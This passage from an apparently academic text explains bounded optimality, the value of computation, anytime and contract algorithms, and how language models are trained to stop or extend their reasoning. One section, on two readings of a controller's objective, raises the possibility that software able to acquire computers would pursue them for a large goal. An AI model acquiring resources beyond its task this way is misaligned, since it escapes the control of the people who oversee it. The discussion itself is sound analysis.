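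With an added controller that takes up half of the machine's time and never changes what the planner does, the quick procedure finishes after two seconds and the slow one would need twelve. The value of the sequence falls from 0.48 to 0.32, a loss of a third for a driver with an ordinary machine. Doubling the machine's speed restores the value to 0.48, so this program is also asymptotically bounded optimal. The looser standard therefore can't be used to decide whether a controller that slows the system by a constant factor is worth including.

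### Finding the best program

Das accepts bounded optimality as the right goal but objects that the designer's problem may itself be intractable. He thinks the theory only moves the burden of being rational from the system to the designer. Conitzer and Sandholm's results support him. Their proof applies whether a person or a program decides in advance how to divide a night's computing time among three cities.

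Russell replies that bounded optimality at least always has a solution. A finite machine can run only finitely many programs, so one of them, or a group of equally good ones, must be the best. Knowing that a best program exists doesn't help much with finding it. For a computer with eight megabytes of memory, the number of possible programs has more than twenty million digits, and Russell and Subramanian don't claim to know the best one for chess. Russell suggests starting with very restricted machines and environments, as in the mail sorter, where the designer can find the best program and prove that it is the best.

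The designer also does this work only once, and Das agrees that it makes more sense to ask for optimisation at that stage than before every decision. If a thousand hours of design save drivers one second per request, the time saved exceeds the time spent after 3.6 million requests. A popular route planner would soon receive that many, but a program written to answer a single research question never would.

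A designer can also let a learning method do part of the work. Russell and Subramanian consider a method that learns one procedure for each running time and estimates its quality from examples. If each learned procedure is within ε of the best one with the same running time, and each estimate of quality is within ε_q of the truth, the resulting program falls short of the best by at most

ε + 2ε_q.

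The estimation error counts twice because the designer may overrate the chosen list and underrate a better one. With ε at 0.02 and ε_q at 0.01, the shortfall is at most 0.04. The learning method can reach this accuracy with high probability from a reasonable number of examples, at least for some kinds of procedure. But the guarantee covers only lists of black-box procedures, and Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve among more general programs.

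Das proposes dropping the requirement of proof and using the best program known for a problem until another does better on the same machine. Engineers can choose between a planner with a controller and one without in this way, since both can run on the same computer and handle the same requests. But this comparison doesn't measure how far the better planner is from the best possible program.

### Not knowing which problems will come

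Das's other objection is that the definition also requires E, the range of situations and their probabilities, and nobody knows what these will be. Even in the simplest model, a mistake about E can lead the designer to choose a much worse program. Suppose the designer expects the driver to leave at any time between 0 and 10 seconds, and therefore installs the quick procedure followed by the slow one. If drivers always leave after five and a half seconds, the slow procedure never finishes and the program is worth 0.4, while the slow procedure alone would have been worth 0.7.

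The problem is worse for systems that have to learn. Das imagines Mary, who makes 100 yes-or-no predictions and finds out after each one whether she was right. In theory, she should start with a probability for every possible pattern and update all of them each time, but this takes far too much computation. There are many practical learning methods, and none is clearly the best across all subjects, so the choice depends on what Mary expects to be asked.

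When a system has many tasks, computing power that it uses for one is unavailable for the others, so the best program overall may not be the best for any single task. Someone who tests that program on one task at a time could wrongly conclude that it is badly designed.

Das's remedy is to test programs on problems as close as possible to those they will face in use. This works well if future problems resemble past ones. Russell and Subramanian's learning guarantee also assumes that the examples and the later problems are similar, in that they come from the same distribution, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. Their learning method also runs outside the system, and they leave open what happens when the system itself learns. If its program is too small to hold good rules for everything it might meet, they expect it will have to plan for a shorter period and rewrite itself as its rules become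 obsolete.

*On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) later gave a definition that covers such systems. They describe a bounded agent by a finite set of internal states, a starting state, a rule for choosing actions in each state, and a rule for changing state after each action and observation. The internal state includes everything the agent has learned and the rules it learns by, so even an agent that keeps revising its behaviour is a single fixed design. The designer's problem is again an argmax, this time over any chosen set of agents. Abel and colleagues say an agent's behaviour has converged when the smallest number of states needed to produce its future behaviour can no longer fall.

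Their definition limits the agent's memory but not its speed. The agent produces an action at every step however much computation that takes, so the definition can't show when further thinking is worth a delay. Das's objection also still applies, because the designer has to choose the environment in which to compare the agents.

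## What does a controller that selects computations optimise?

A controller that follows the formula for the value of computation maximises the expected utility of the final choice minus c for each computation. Before the controller can apply the formula, somebody must specify the utility, the beliefs behind the expectation, the size of c, and the horizon, meaning which decisions count.

The designer supplies the utility, which the program need not represent in Russell and Subramanian's theory. The program supplies the beliefs, which may be false. The cost c should come from whoever pays or waits for the computing, and the designer usually sets the horizon. In a route planner, the designer decides that travel time matters and scenery doesn't, the planner's forecasts are its beliefs, and c should depend on how much the driver minds waiting. The designer also decides whether to treat each request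 as a separate problem or as part of a week of commuting.

### The exchange rate between computing and results

The driver with a train to catch can take the main road or a back road of unknown reliability, and each simulated drive costs 10 pence. If missing the train costs £1, c is 0.1 and the best policy runs no simulations, which leaves the driver with a 50 per cent chance of catching it. If missing it costs £2, c is 0.05 and the best policy runs exactly one simulation, which raises the chance to 58 per cent. If missing it costs £10, c is 0.01 and the best policy runs 2.8 simulations on average, which raises the chance to about 60.5 per cent. The roads, the beliefs about them and the method of calculation are the same in all three cases.

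So c is an exchange rate between computing and results. We can use decision theory to work out what follows from a given rate, but not to set the rate itself, such as how many pence a train is worth.

Ni, Abulkhanov and colleagues (2026), in *Same Beliefs, Different Policies*, separated the rate from the beliefs in a system that tells a language model when to stop reasoning. They trained a small network to read the model's internal states and predict whether the current answer is right, whether the final answer will be right, whether a right answer will be available at some later point, and whether the current answer matches the final one. None of these predictions depends on the rate, λ, which is the penalty for each token (the unit of text that a language model produces). They then fitted a simple stopping rule for each value of λ, counting a right answer as 1 and subtracting λ for every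 token.

Suppose the current answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right, and another 4,000 tokens would raise this to 70 per cent. If λ, the penalty per token, is 0.00001, the total penalty is 0.04, which is less than the gain of 0.1, so the model should continue. If λ is 0.00005, the penalty is 0.2 and the model should stop. Ni and colleagues tested both values, and found that their rule rarely stopped the model early when λ was low, but when λ was high it stopped the model wherever finishing was unlikely to improve on the current answer. With suitable settings, the system cut the number of tokens by 41 per cent in one model and 51 per cent in another, without loss of accuracy on average over five sets of mathematics problems. But the researchers chose the values of λ, and the experiment doesn't show which value is right.

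The same ambiguity arises when someone observes a system stop. A planner that quits after one simulation may have a high c, or it may estimate that a second would add little. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) points out that people and language models could expect the same gain in accuracy from another step but value it differently. Thinking time alone therefore doesn't reveal what either of them expected.

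### Money, delay, energy and missed alternatives

To use a single c, somebody has to express every kind of cost in the same unit. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, use dollars. They score a language model's answer as

r = −(C + λ_L·L + λ_E·E),

where C is the bill for computing, L is the delay, and E is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 otherwise. The price of an error, λ_E, is the sum that would leave the organisation using the model indifferent between taking the money and suffering the error. The price of delay, λ_L, works the same way.

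In their examples, a hospital that uses a model to take medical notes might lose over $100 from an error and $1 from each minute of delay. An online shop might lose only $1 from an error in its search results, but it loses customers with every extra tenth of a second. If another minute of computing lowered the error rate from 10 to 5 per cent, it would save the hospital over $5 for $1 of delay, but it would save the shop only five cents and lose the customer.

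They also used hard mathematics questions to compare models that reason at length with models that answer directly. When delay costs nothing, the reasoning models are the better choice even if an error costs well under a dollar. When delay costs $10 a minute, they are the better choice only if an error costs about $10 or more.

The price of an error depends on whose losses count. For medical diagnosis, Zellinger and Thomson start from an average malpractice payment of about $500,000 and estimate that one error in 1,500 leads to a justified lawsuit, which gives a cost to the hospital of $333 per error. This figure excludes the harm to patients who never sue. Users and the companies that run the models may disagree about the other prices too.

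Delay is also harder to value than money because the loss per minute is rarely constant. Russell and Subramanian give keeping a taxi waiting as an example of a steady cost per minute, but add that, strictly speaking, no such cases exist. Utility has a minimum, so losses can't continue at the same rate for ever. A constant c is a reasonable approximation over short periods.

When a computer runs on mains electricity, the energy it uses is part of the cost of computing. A drone computes using the same battery that keeps it in the air, so the energy a calculation uses matters more when the battery is nearly empty. The objective includes the damage from generating the electricity only if someone adds a price for it.

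Even when computation is free, using it on one problem can leave too little for another. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) study language models that must solve several problems in order within a strict token limit. They train a model to predict how much reasoning a problem needs and to decide whether to attempt it. Suppose 500 tokens remain for two questions. Using them on the first would raise its chance of a right answer by 0.1, while using them on the second would raise its chance by 0.3. Using them on the first therefore gives up the 0.3 gain on the second. If the second question were so easy that it didn't need the tokens, nothing would be lost. A controller that has information only about the first question cannot calculate this loss.

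### Quality by the controller's own estimate

A controller can only maximise its own estimate of quality. Suppose it gives its answer a 0.95 chance of being right, but answers of this kind are right only 70 per cent of the time. It could run a check that would correct any error, with a penalty of 0.10 for the computation used. It estimates that the check would add only 0.05, so it skips the check. The check would actually add 0.30, or 0.20 after the penalty.

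| | Controller's estimate | True average |
|---|---|---|
| Answer without checking | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Check first, after the cost | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The controller has followed its objective perfectly, and its own records would show a better result than checking could have achieved. By skipping the check, it also misses the evidence that would have revealed the overconfidence. The designer could make it check by lowering c, but it would then also run wasteful checks on questions where 0.95 was accurate.

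A controller with wrong beliefs can still choose correctly. Checking is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is below 0.90, so a controller that estimates 0.99 when the true chance is 0.92 is still right to skip the check. But wrong beliefs can also make a harmful computation look useful. The earlier planner takes its forecasts at face value and has a main road that takes eleven minutes. It expects one forecast of a back road to save half a minute on average, because half the time the forecast will be ten minutes and it will take that road. The back road actually takes twelve minutes, so the forecast adds half a minute on average.

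*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) measured how large such errors can be. A small language model was given factual questions and could either answer at once or look up a document first, for a smaller reward. On average, the model's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 0.618 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was right about 23 per cent of the time without looking anything up, so a gap that large must have come mainly from overconfidence. A correction fitted to other questions reduced the gap to 0.029.

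They also tested whether the model could use good probabilities when given them. One of three boxes held a prize. The model could commit to a box or first open boxes to check, but each check reduced the final reward. With the probabilities and time to reason, it followed the best policy in 94 per cent of cases. This fell to 20 per cent with the probabilities but no reasoning, and to 23 per cent with reasoning but no probabilities, as expected given that the best policy depends on them. The improvement was much smaller on the factual questions, where giving the model its corrected confidence raised the average reward from 0.283 to 0.293.

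### When work carries over to later decisions

A forecast that takes a minute to compute and saves half a minute per trip loses time if it is used for only one trip. If it stays valid for five trips, it saves two and a half minutes for the same minute of computation. The value of the computation therefore depends on the horizon over which the designer counts its benefits. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) studies a step of this kind, in which a learner uses resources to make a new family of hypotheses available and benefits from it in every remaining round, so the step is worth less when fewer rounds remain.

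In Hay and colleagues' Go program, carrying work over affects both sides of the comparison. The constant c is the value of a saved simulation later in the game, so it measures only what the program gives up by running the simulation now. Hay and colleagues doubted that anyone could estimate this value accurately. Their constant can't be exactly right, because a simulation saved on the last move is worth nothing.

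Simulations can also be useful on later moves, because the program keeps those that pass through the position it reaches. This reuse should raise their value, but Hay and colleagues valued each simulation as if the program discarded it after the current move. Their program won even more often when neither it nor its opponent could reuse simulations, as one would expect if the formula then fitted the problem better.

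### Training on a reward

A controller that calculates with an explicit utility responds at once when someone changes c. Training on a reward instead adjusts a network's parameters so that its behaviour earns more reward on the practice problems. The reward serves as the designer's utility, but the trained network need not represent the reward or compare benefits with costs when it runs. For example, a model trained as in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* can answer a question without calculating the value of its reasoning.

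Ding and colleagues trained an agent with a reward that included penalties for its actions, but the agent did not adapt to the size of those penalties. It had to write code to read a data file of unknown format. It could first run small tests that revealed parts of the format, or it could guess the format from the file's name and try the code. Tests and attempts both reduced the reward, by amounts that varied between tasks and were given in the prompt. Training raised the average reward from 0.229 to 0.259, yet the agent always ran a test before its first attempt, even when the penalty for an attempt was small. When the prompt also gave probabilities for each format, the trained agent varied its approach with the penalties, and its average reward was 0.268. Always testing first therefore reduced the average reward only slightly, which may be why training did not remove the habit.

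A correct reward can also produce a very poor policy. Ni and colleagues trained their stopping network directly on the utility they wanted, starting from random parameters. It learned either never to stop the model early, which scored 0.627, or always to stop it at the first opportunity, which scored 0.181. The version that first learned to make predictions scored 0.669. Direct training can fail this way because the training signal at each stopping point is proportional to π(1 − π), where π is the probability of stopping there. This is 0.25 when π is 0.5 and about 0.001 when π is 0.999, so a network that has become nearly certain receives almost no correction. The failure isn't inevitable, since an earlier system called OS-Pruner trains on the same kind of utility and did well in Ni and colleagues' tests. But OS-Pruner builds the token price into its parameters, and it needed a separate training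 run for each of five prices to reach its full performance.

### Pursuing an objective badly and pursuing the wrong one

A route planner that tries to minimise driving time may send the driver down a slow road because it forecasts traffic badly. One that minimises tolls may do the same even with perfect forecasts. Better forecasts or more computing should help the first planner, but would only make the second more reliable at avoiding tolls.

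Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, draw this distinction for language models. Value misalignment means that a model has learned the wrong values. Irrationality means that it fails to produce the answers that are best by the values it has. They measure irrationality by "rational value risk",

R(d) = E[U | d°] − E[U | d],

where d is the model's actual way of reasoning and d° is the way that would achieve the highest expected utility.

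Their clearest evidence comes from majority voting. On a set of mathematics problems, the eight-billion-parameter model Tülu 3 had a risk of 0.333 when it combined two answers and 0.182 when it combined 32. Voting doesn't change the model's parameters or any values it has learned, so at least the part of the shortfall that voting removed came from poor execution. Earlier stages of training had also reduced the risk without removing it.

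The measure doesn't separate the two failures as well as the definition does. On mathematics and programming problems, Qian and He set the best achievable utility to 1, which makes the risk equal to the error rate. A model that is too small to solve an olympiad problem then counts as irrational, even if no way of using it would do better. Bounded optimality avoids this by comparing a program only with others that the same machine can run. The measurements also use the benchmark's utility, which may not be the one the model pursues. The planner that minimises tolls would have a high risk on a test of driving time, however rational it was.

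The measure also ignores how much computation the model uses. On a set of school mathematics problems, raising Tülu 3's reasoning limit from 256 to 2,048 tokens lowered its risk from 0.152 to 0.123. If the model used its full limit each time, this reduction would outweigh the penalty for the extra tokens only if λ, the penalty per token, were below about 0.000016, which is within the range that Ni and colleagues tested. Qian and He count the longer reasoning as more rational whatever the value of λ.

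Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, study this distinction by asking models the same question many times. They split a model's error into bias, which is the error of its typical answer, and variance, which is the scatter around that answer. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has only bias. They interpret bias as consistent pursuit of a wrong objective and variance as failure to pursue any objective consistently. Across several models released in 2025, variance made up a larger share of the error on questions that took longer reasoning. Among attempts at the same question, longer ones were also less consistent, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the result.

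These results suggest that long reasoning in those models was not a steady pursuit of a hidden aim. But bias is weaker evidence of a wrong objective than Hägele and colleagues' interpretation implies. The overconfident controller above has the objective its designer intended, yet it consistently errs by skipping its check. Finding the cause would require correcting its beliefs and seeing whether the error remained.

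### Two readings of the objective

On one reading, the objective of a self-directing tool covers only its answers and how much computing it uses. The formula has no term for whether the driver follows the advice or for the planner's own survival or influence, so it gives the planner no reason to interfere with the world. The value of perfect information also limits how much computing the best policy will do on average.

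On the other reading, selecting computations is already a rudimentary form of goal pursuit. The controller compares possible steps by how much each would contribute to a result, changes course when the evidence changes, and continues as long as that seems worthwhile. Yudkowsky had this in mind when he said that a machine needs goals to decide how to think. The Go program even saves a resource because it will be useful later.

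The mathematics supports part of each reading. If the best policy runs E[N] computations on average, a small reduction in c raises its value by E[N] times the reduction. In the train example, lowering c from 0.01 to 0.009 raises the value by about 0.0028. The planner would therefore do better with a lower c, and the only reason it doesn't pursue one is that none of its options would lower c. The possible gain is also limited, since reducing c to zero would raise the value only from 0.577 to 0.625. For a request such as "cure this disease", the possible gain could be enormous, and software able to acquire computers would have a reason to do so, as in Bostrom's example.

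Whether the first reading fits therefore depends as much on the available computations as on the objective. It fits a planner that can only run simulations and show a route, but it fits less well when a "computation" can affect the world. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies metareasoning to agents that operate software through its screens. It notes that such an agent may have to interact with a program just to observe something, and that a single tool call may both return information and carry out actions. If the controller values that call only for the information it returns, its objective leaves out the effects of those actions.

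## Can the decision to stop be left to the user?

A driver waiting for a route can judge how much the wait matters better than the planner can estimate it. The planner could therefore keep improving its route, show the best one so far, and let the driver decide when to leave. Nobody would then have to set a value in the planner for how much each second of waiting matters.

The decision can be left to the user only if the tool has an answer ready whenever the user stops it. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the term "anytime algorithm" in 1988, while working on planning under time pressure, and Horvitz studied similar methods at about the same time. Boddy's later paper *Anytime Problem Solving Using Dynamic Programming* defines anytime algorithms as those that "return some answer for any allocation of time". *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys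 their use in tasks such as controlling mobile robots, where computing the best possible answer is either infeasible or not worthwhile.

### Performance profiles

A performance profile is a curve that gives the expected quality of an algorithm's answer for each amount of computing time. To measure one, a designer runs the algorithm on many sample problems, scores its answer at regular intervals, and averages the scores for each time. For a route planner, the score could be the driving time of the best possible route divided by the driving time of the route found so far. The designer can find the best routes beforehand by letting a program run to completion.

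Suppose the average quality is 0.7 after one second, 0.9 after five and 0.95 after twenty. Most of the benefit comes early, so few drivers should wait for twenty seconds. But an average of 0.9 could mean that half of the requests have reached 1 after five seconds and the other half only 0.8. Drivers with easy requests should leave, while those with hard ones might gain by waiting, but the average curve doesn't distinguish them. A more detailed profile gives the probability of each later quality given the present quality. It takes more samples to measure, but it accounts for the current run's progress.

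### Interruptible and contract algorithms

A user can stop an interruptible algorithm at any moment and take its best answer so far. In hill climbing, for example, a route planner starts with any route, tries small changes, and keeps each change that shortens the drive.

A contract algorithm must be given its running time before it starts. For example, a planner might divide the map into squares, plan from square to square, and size the squares to finish just in time. Given ten seconds, it uses small squares and finds a good route, but a driver who leaves after nine seconds may get no route. Still, *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* (Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues, 2002) points out that contract algorithms are often easier to design and maintain than algorithms that can be interrupted at any time.

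Joining two interruptible algorithms can also produce a contract algorithm. Suppose a planner forecasts the traffic and then searches for a route, and both steps give better results with more time. With twenty seconds, it might spend ten on each. A driver who leaves after ten seconds gets a good forecast but no route. The planner needs the total time in advance to divide it well.

In 1991 Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein proposed a simple way to make any contract algorithm interruptible. The system runs the algorithm for 1 second, then 2, then 4, doubling the time with each run, and keeps the answer from the longest finished run. The nth run lasts 2^(n−1) seconds and ends 2^n − 1 seconds after the start.

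The worst moment to interrupt is just before a run ends, when the system has spent the time but doesn't yet have the answer. Just before run n + 1 ends, the elapsed time divided by the length of the longest finished run is

(2^(n+1) − 1) / 2^(n−1) = 4 − 1/2^(n−1).

The ratio of elapsed time to the longest finished run is always less than 4. Just before the fifteenth second, for instance, the longest finished run lasted four seconds, and just before the thirty-first, it lasted eight. The worst such ratio a schedule can produce is called its acceleration ratio, because a machine that much faster would make up for the loss.

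The effect on quality depends on the performance profile. If a run of t seconds has quality 1 − e^(−0.1t), an interruption just before 15 seconds gives an answer of quality 0.33, compared with 0.78 for a single run of 15 seconds. The gap is much smaller just before 127 seconds, at 0.96 compared with almost 1, because the curve is nearly flat by then.

### Why four is the best ratio

Runs that grow by a different factor do worse. If each run is a times as long as the one before, the acceleration ratio is

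a² / (a − 1),

which is smallest when a is 2. Tripling the length each time gives 4.5, and so does increasing it by half. With slow growth the system repeats too much work, and with fast growth an interruption can waste a very long run.

Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing (1999), in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*, considered every possible sequence and found that none has a ratio below 4. A short argument, adapted from a proof by Bernstein and colleagues, shows why. Let H_n be the time at which the nth run ends, and suppose the runs get longer. For the ratio to be at most R, the longest finished run must be long enough when run n + 1 is about to end:

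H_(n+1) ≤ R(H_n − H_(n−1)).

Let g_n be the growth factor H_(n+1)/H_n. Dividing both sides by H_n gives

g_n ≤ R(1 − 1/g_(n−1)).

If R is less than 4, the right-hand side is smaller than g_(n−1) by at least 2√R − R, a fixed positive amount. The growth factor therefore falls by at least that much with every run and eventually drops below 1. But total elapsed time can't shrink, so no schedule has a ratio below 4.

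The proof assumes that every run starts from scratch on one processor. Some algorithms can reuse results from a short run in the next one. With several processors, the system can work on a long run while shorter ones finish elsewhere. Bernstein and colleagues prove that the best ratio for m processors is

(m + 1)^((m+1)/m) / m,

or about 2.6 for two processors and 1.4 for ten.

### Predicting when the user will stop

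The time of the interruption may be roughly predictable. For example, a hospital may know that doctors will consult its diagnosis program just before a scheduled operation. *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (Angelopoulos and Kamali, 2020) examines how much such a prediction can help if it may be wrong.

Suppose the planner expects the driver to leave after 60 seconds. With the ordinary schedule, the sixth run ends at 63 seconds, so the driver gets the answer from a 16-second run. If the planner shortens every run by about 5 per cent, the sixth run lasts 30.5 seconds and ends at exactly 60. A correct prediction reduces the ratio from almost 4 to about 2, and the worst-case ratio is still 4. A designer willing to accept a worst case of 4.5 can instead make each run three times as long as the one before, and a correct prediction reduces the ratio to 1.5.

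A very small error can eliminate the benefit. If the driver leaves at 59 seconds, the long run hasn't finished, and the best answer comes from a run of about 15 seconds. Angelopoulos and Kamali therefore add a buffer. If the planner aims to finish the long run at 54 seconds, that run lasts only 27.4 seconds, but the driver can leave up to six seconds early and still get the answer from that run.

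A prediction can also give several possible times or a probability for each time. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the best guarantees for both cases among schedules whose worst-case ratio is 4. If the interruption will come at one of k known times, the ratio is at most 2^(2−1/k), which is 2 for one time, 2.83 for two and 3.17 for three. If the prediction is a probability distribution, the average interruption time is at most about 2.77 times the average length of the longest finished run. For the hardest distribution to plan for, small errors in the prediction cause only small losses.

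*Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Angelopoulos, Dürr and Melidi, 2025) covers how to choose among schedules with a worst case of 4. A designer can pick the one that stays closest to an ideal schedule across a range of errors, or give more weight to bad outcomes if the user dislikes risk.

### Programs for any time pressure

Russell and Subramanian used the doubling schedule to build what they call a universal program. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, and so on. A machine four times as fast does 4t seconds' worth of work in t seconds, so by then it has finished a program designed for a deadline of at least t on the ordinary machine. Four times the speed is enough if each program in the sequence is the best for its deadline. If some need a machine up to k times as fast to match the best, the universal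 program needs a machine 4k times as fast.

The three procedures in the earlier example have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. For deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, the best choices are nothing, the first procedure, the first again, and the third. If the deadline is again spread evenly over ten seconds, the universal program is worth 0.55 on the faster machine. On the ordinary machine, where the third procedure would finish at 11 seconds, it is worth 0.16, compared with 0.25 for the best sequence. So on the same hardware, not having to know the deadline lowers the program's value.

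The guarantee covers any form of time pressure that leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. It doesn't cover Horvitz's ventilator example, in which delay can change which treatment is better.

A universal program also can't determine when to stop. If each second of computation reduces the result's value by c, the right stopping time depends on c, which the program doesn't contain. Russell and Subramanian offer two solutions. A signal can mark the deadline, as when a driver presses a button, or someone can give the program an "aspiration level", a quality at which it should stop. The term comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who studied decision-makers that settle for the first option they consider good enough.

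Setting the level takes the same information as setting the stopping time. In the earlier choice between a quick and a slow procedure, whoever sets the level must know whether c is above 0.075, even though the program doesn't need the value of c.

### Letting the program watch its own progress

A program can instead decide when to stop by checking its progress as it runs. Eric Hansen and Zilberstein developed this method, called monitoring, in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* (2001). The monitor observes the quality of the current answer, or an estimate of it, and the time elapsed. It compares stopping now with running until the next check. If checks come at intervals of Δ, the value of having quality q at time t is

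V(q, t) = max{ U(q, t), Σ_q′ p(q′ | q) V(q′, t + Δ) − m }.

Here U(q, t) is the utility of stopping, p(q′ | q) comes from the detailed performance profile, and m is the utility lost with each check. The designer works backwards from the latest time worth considering and stores the results in a table, so the program only has to look up what to do. A fuller version also sets how long to wait before the next check. Carlin and Zilberstein (2011) note in *Decentralized Monitoring of Distributed Anytime Algorithms* that monitoring can be treated as a Markov decision process. Its only metalevel actions are to continue, check or stop, so the monitor doesn't choose which roads to examine.

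Suppose the planner starts with a route worth 0.4. Every ten seconds of search has an even chance of finding the best route, which is worth 0.8, and every ten seconds of waiting lowers the result's value by 0.1. If the planner must fix its running time in advance, the best average result is 0.5, from running for either ten or twenty seconds. Suppose instead that a monitor stops the search as soon as the planner finds the best route. This takes twenty seconds on average, so the average result is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, assuming the checks themselves don't lower the value.

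The monitor makes about two checks per request, so it beats the fixed time only if each check reduces the value by less than 0.05. It also needs to recognise a good route. If it can make only one check every ten seconds, and each check is independently wrong one time in four, the best policy is worth about 0.53. The errors remove two-thirds of the advantage. If the search always found the good route after exactly twenty seconds, checking would provide no useful information, and a timer would work just as well.

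### What the user keeps and loses

Letting the user decide when to stop doesn't determine whether a tool chooses its other computations. A driver with a stop button controls how long the planner runs, but not which roads it examines. A hill-climbing planner still has to choose which change to try next, which it might do by a fixed rule or by estimating the value of each computation. A planner that follows the doubling schedule may make no choices at run time.

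To stop at the right time, the driver also needs information that the planner has. The driver may know that the train is late, so another minute of waiting does no harm. But an eleven-minute route on the screen doesn't show whether further search is likely to find a better one. The planner could also display a lower limit on the travel time, such as the time needed to drive the straight-line distance at the highest speed limit. If no route can take less than ten and a half minutes, waiting can shorten the drive by at most half a minute. The planner could also use its performance profile to show the chance of finding a better route in the next ten seconds.

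Watching the answer improve can mislead a user about when to stop. With the doubling schedule, the screen doesn't change between seconds 31 and 63, and then a much better route may appear. A driver who takes this pause to mean the search is finished will leave too early. The same can happen with any algorithm that has a long setup phase.

People are also slow and have other things to do. In the monitoring example, a driver who has to stop packing to look at the screen may lose more than 0.05 each time, in which case a timer is better. Nobody can stop a calculation by hand at the right hundredth of a second, or watch a million requests a day. Users can instead state once how much quality they would give up for a shorter wait, and let a monitor in the tool use that to decide when to stop.

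### Language models that can answer at any time

A language model that reasons before it answers isn't automatically interruptible, because it may not have written an answer when the user stops it. The system can then mark the reasoning as finished and have the model answer from what it has written so far. But training usually rewards only the answer given after the complete reasoning, so it does little to encourage useful results early in the reasoning.

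Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, train a model on cut-off reasoning directly. For each question, the model writes up to 8,000 tokens of reasoning. The training program cuts this off after 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, has the model write several short answers from each portion, and checks them. Training then maximises

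E[Σ_j P_j r(x, z_≤b_j)],

where x is the question, z_≤b_j is the first b_j tokens of reasoning, r is the average reward for answers based on them, and P_j is the weight given to that cut-off. With equal weights, reasoning that first leads to a right answer at the 4,000-token cut-off, and still does at the later ones, earns 0.75. Reasoning that gets there only at 8,000 tokens earns 0.25. Ordinary training would reward both equally.

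Qi and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 40,000 mathematics problems. At every length they tested, it outperformed the same model trained with GRPO, a standard method that rewards only the final answer. Not all of this gain came from rewarding early answers, because a version rewarded only at 8,000 tokens also beat GRPO at every length. They attribute that version's advantage to training the short answers separately and to less noisy estimates of progress. Equal weights helped most when the reasoning was short.

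Qi and colleagues suggest that a busy service could interrupt requests once their answers are likely to be accurate enough, and let others run longer when it has spare capacity. So it may be the operator, rather than the user, who stops the model. Either can also extend the reasoning without starting again, which avoids the repeated runs that cause the factor of four.

Other training methods use a fixed limit or tell the model the limit in advance. *Scalable Chain of Thoughts via Elastic Reasoning* (2025) gives separate token allowances to the reasoning and the written solution, so that long reasoning can't use up the space for an answer. Training always cut off the reasoning at about 1,000 tokens, but the model also worked well with other limits. *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026) also averages the reward over many limits, but its model receives the limit along with the question.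 The model can therefore plan its reasoning to fit the limit, which makes this method closer to a contract algorithm.

In *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data*, Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly existing models reach good answers. They cut off each model's reasoning at up to fifteen points and had the model answer from the partial reasoning. Their Anytime Index is the area under the curve of the best score so far, divided by the area for a method that had the highest score from the start. If the highest score is 0.6, a model that scores 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6 at three evenly spaced points has an index of 0.83, while one that scores 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 has an index of 0.5.

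They also tried to raise the index without training. For each length, they gave the model two examples of its own reasoning, one that had led to a good answer and one that had led to a bad answer. Averaged over trip planning, competition mathematics and science questions, the index rose for all seven models, from about 1 point for GPT-4o to 11 points for GPT-oss-120B on a 100-point scale. But on the mathematics problems alone, the index fell for GPT-oss-120B and GPT-4.1.

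More reasoning can also make these models' answers worse. With ordinary prompting, GPT-oss-120B averaged 43.9 per cent on the mathematics problems across all cut-off points but scored 32.0 per cent at the last one. The index does not reflect this decline because it uses the best score so far, while a user who stops the model gets its latest answer. In trip planning, a program can check how many of the traveller's requirements each plan meets and keep the best plan. Mathematics problems often have no such check, so a user who waits longer may get a wrong answer in place of a right one without noticing.

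## Why did AI systems before language models rarely reason about their own computation?

By 1990, researchers had formulas for the value of computation, algorithms that could stop at any moment, and demonstrations such as Protos, but few working systems ever estimated what their own computations were worth. *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments* (Budd, Lacerda and Hawes, 2026) reports that designers usually give a planning agent a fixed time to think before it acts. Budd, Lacerda and Hawes knew of only one practical method for adjusting that time while an agent acts under uncertainty, the 2015 controller of Lin and colleagues.

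### What the surveys found

*A Survey of Research in Deliberative Real-Time Artificial Intelligence* (Garvey and Lesser, 1993) reviewed systems that had to reason under time pressure. It noted that researchers tried to do as much of the work as possible at design time, especially when building actual applications. One example is ABE/RT, a toolkit that its developers used for a prototype of the Pilot's Associate, an assistant for pilots in flight. The designers listed several ways of responding to each kind of event, with the longest time each could take. They also defined modes, such as take-off or the loss of an engine, and allocated resources to the responses by hand for each mode.

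Most of the systems in the survey controlled their computation in some way, but few compared the benefit of a computation with the time it took. The table adds Protos for comparison.

| System | What it controlled | How |
|---|---|---|
| ABE/RT | which response to run | a plan that people made for each mode |
| RTA*, a search method | how far to look ahead | a depth that fits the time allowed for each move |
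| Guardian, a patient monitor | how long to spend choosing its next step | stop at a good enough step or at a time limit |
| Bonissone and Halverson's classifier | the order of its diagnostic plans | expected utility, updated as results arrive |
| Protos | when to stop calculating | expected improvement minus the loss from delay |

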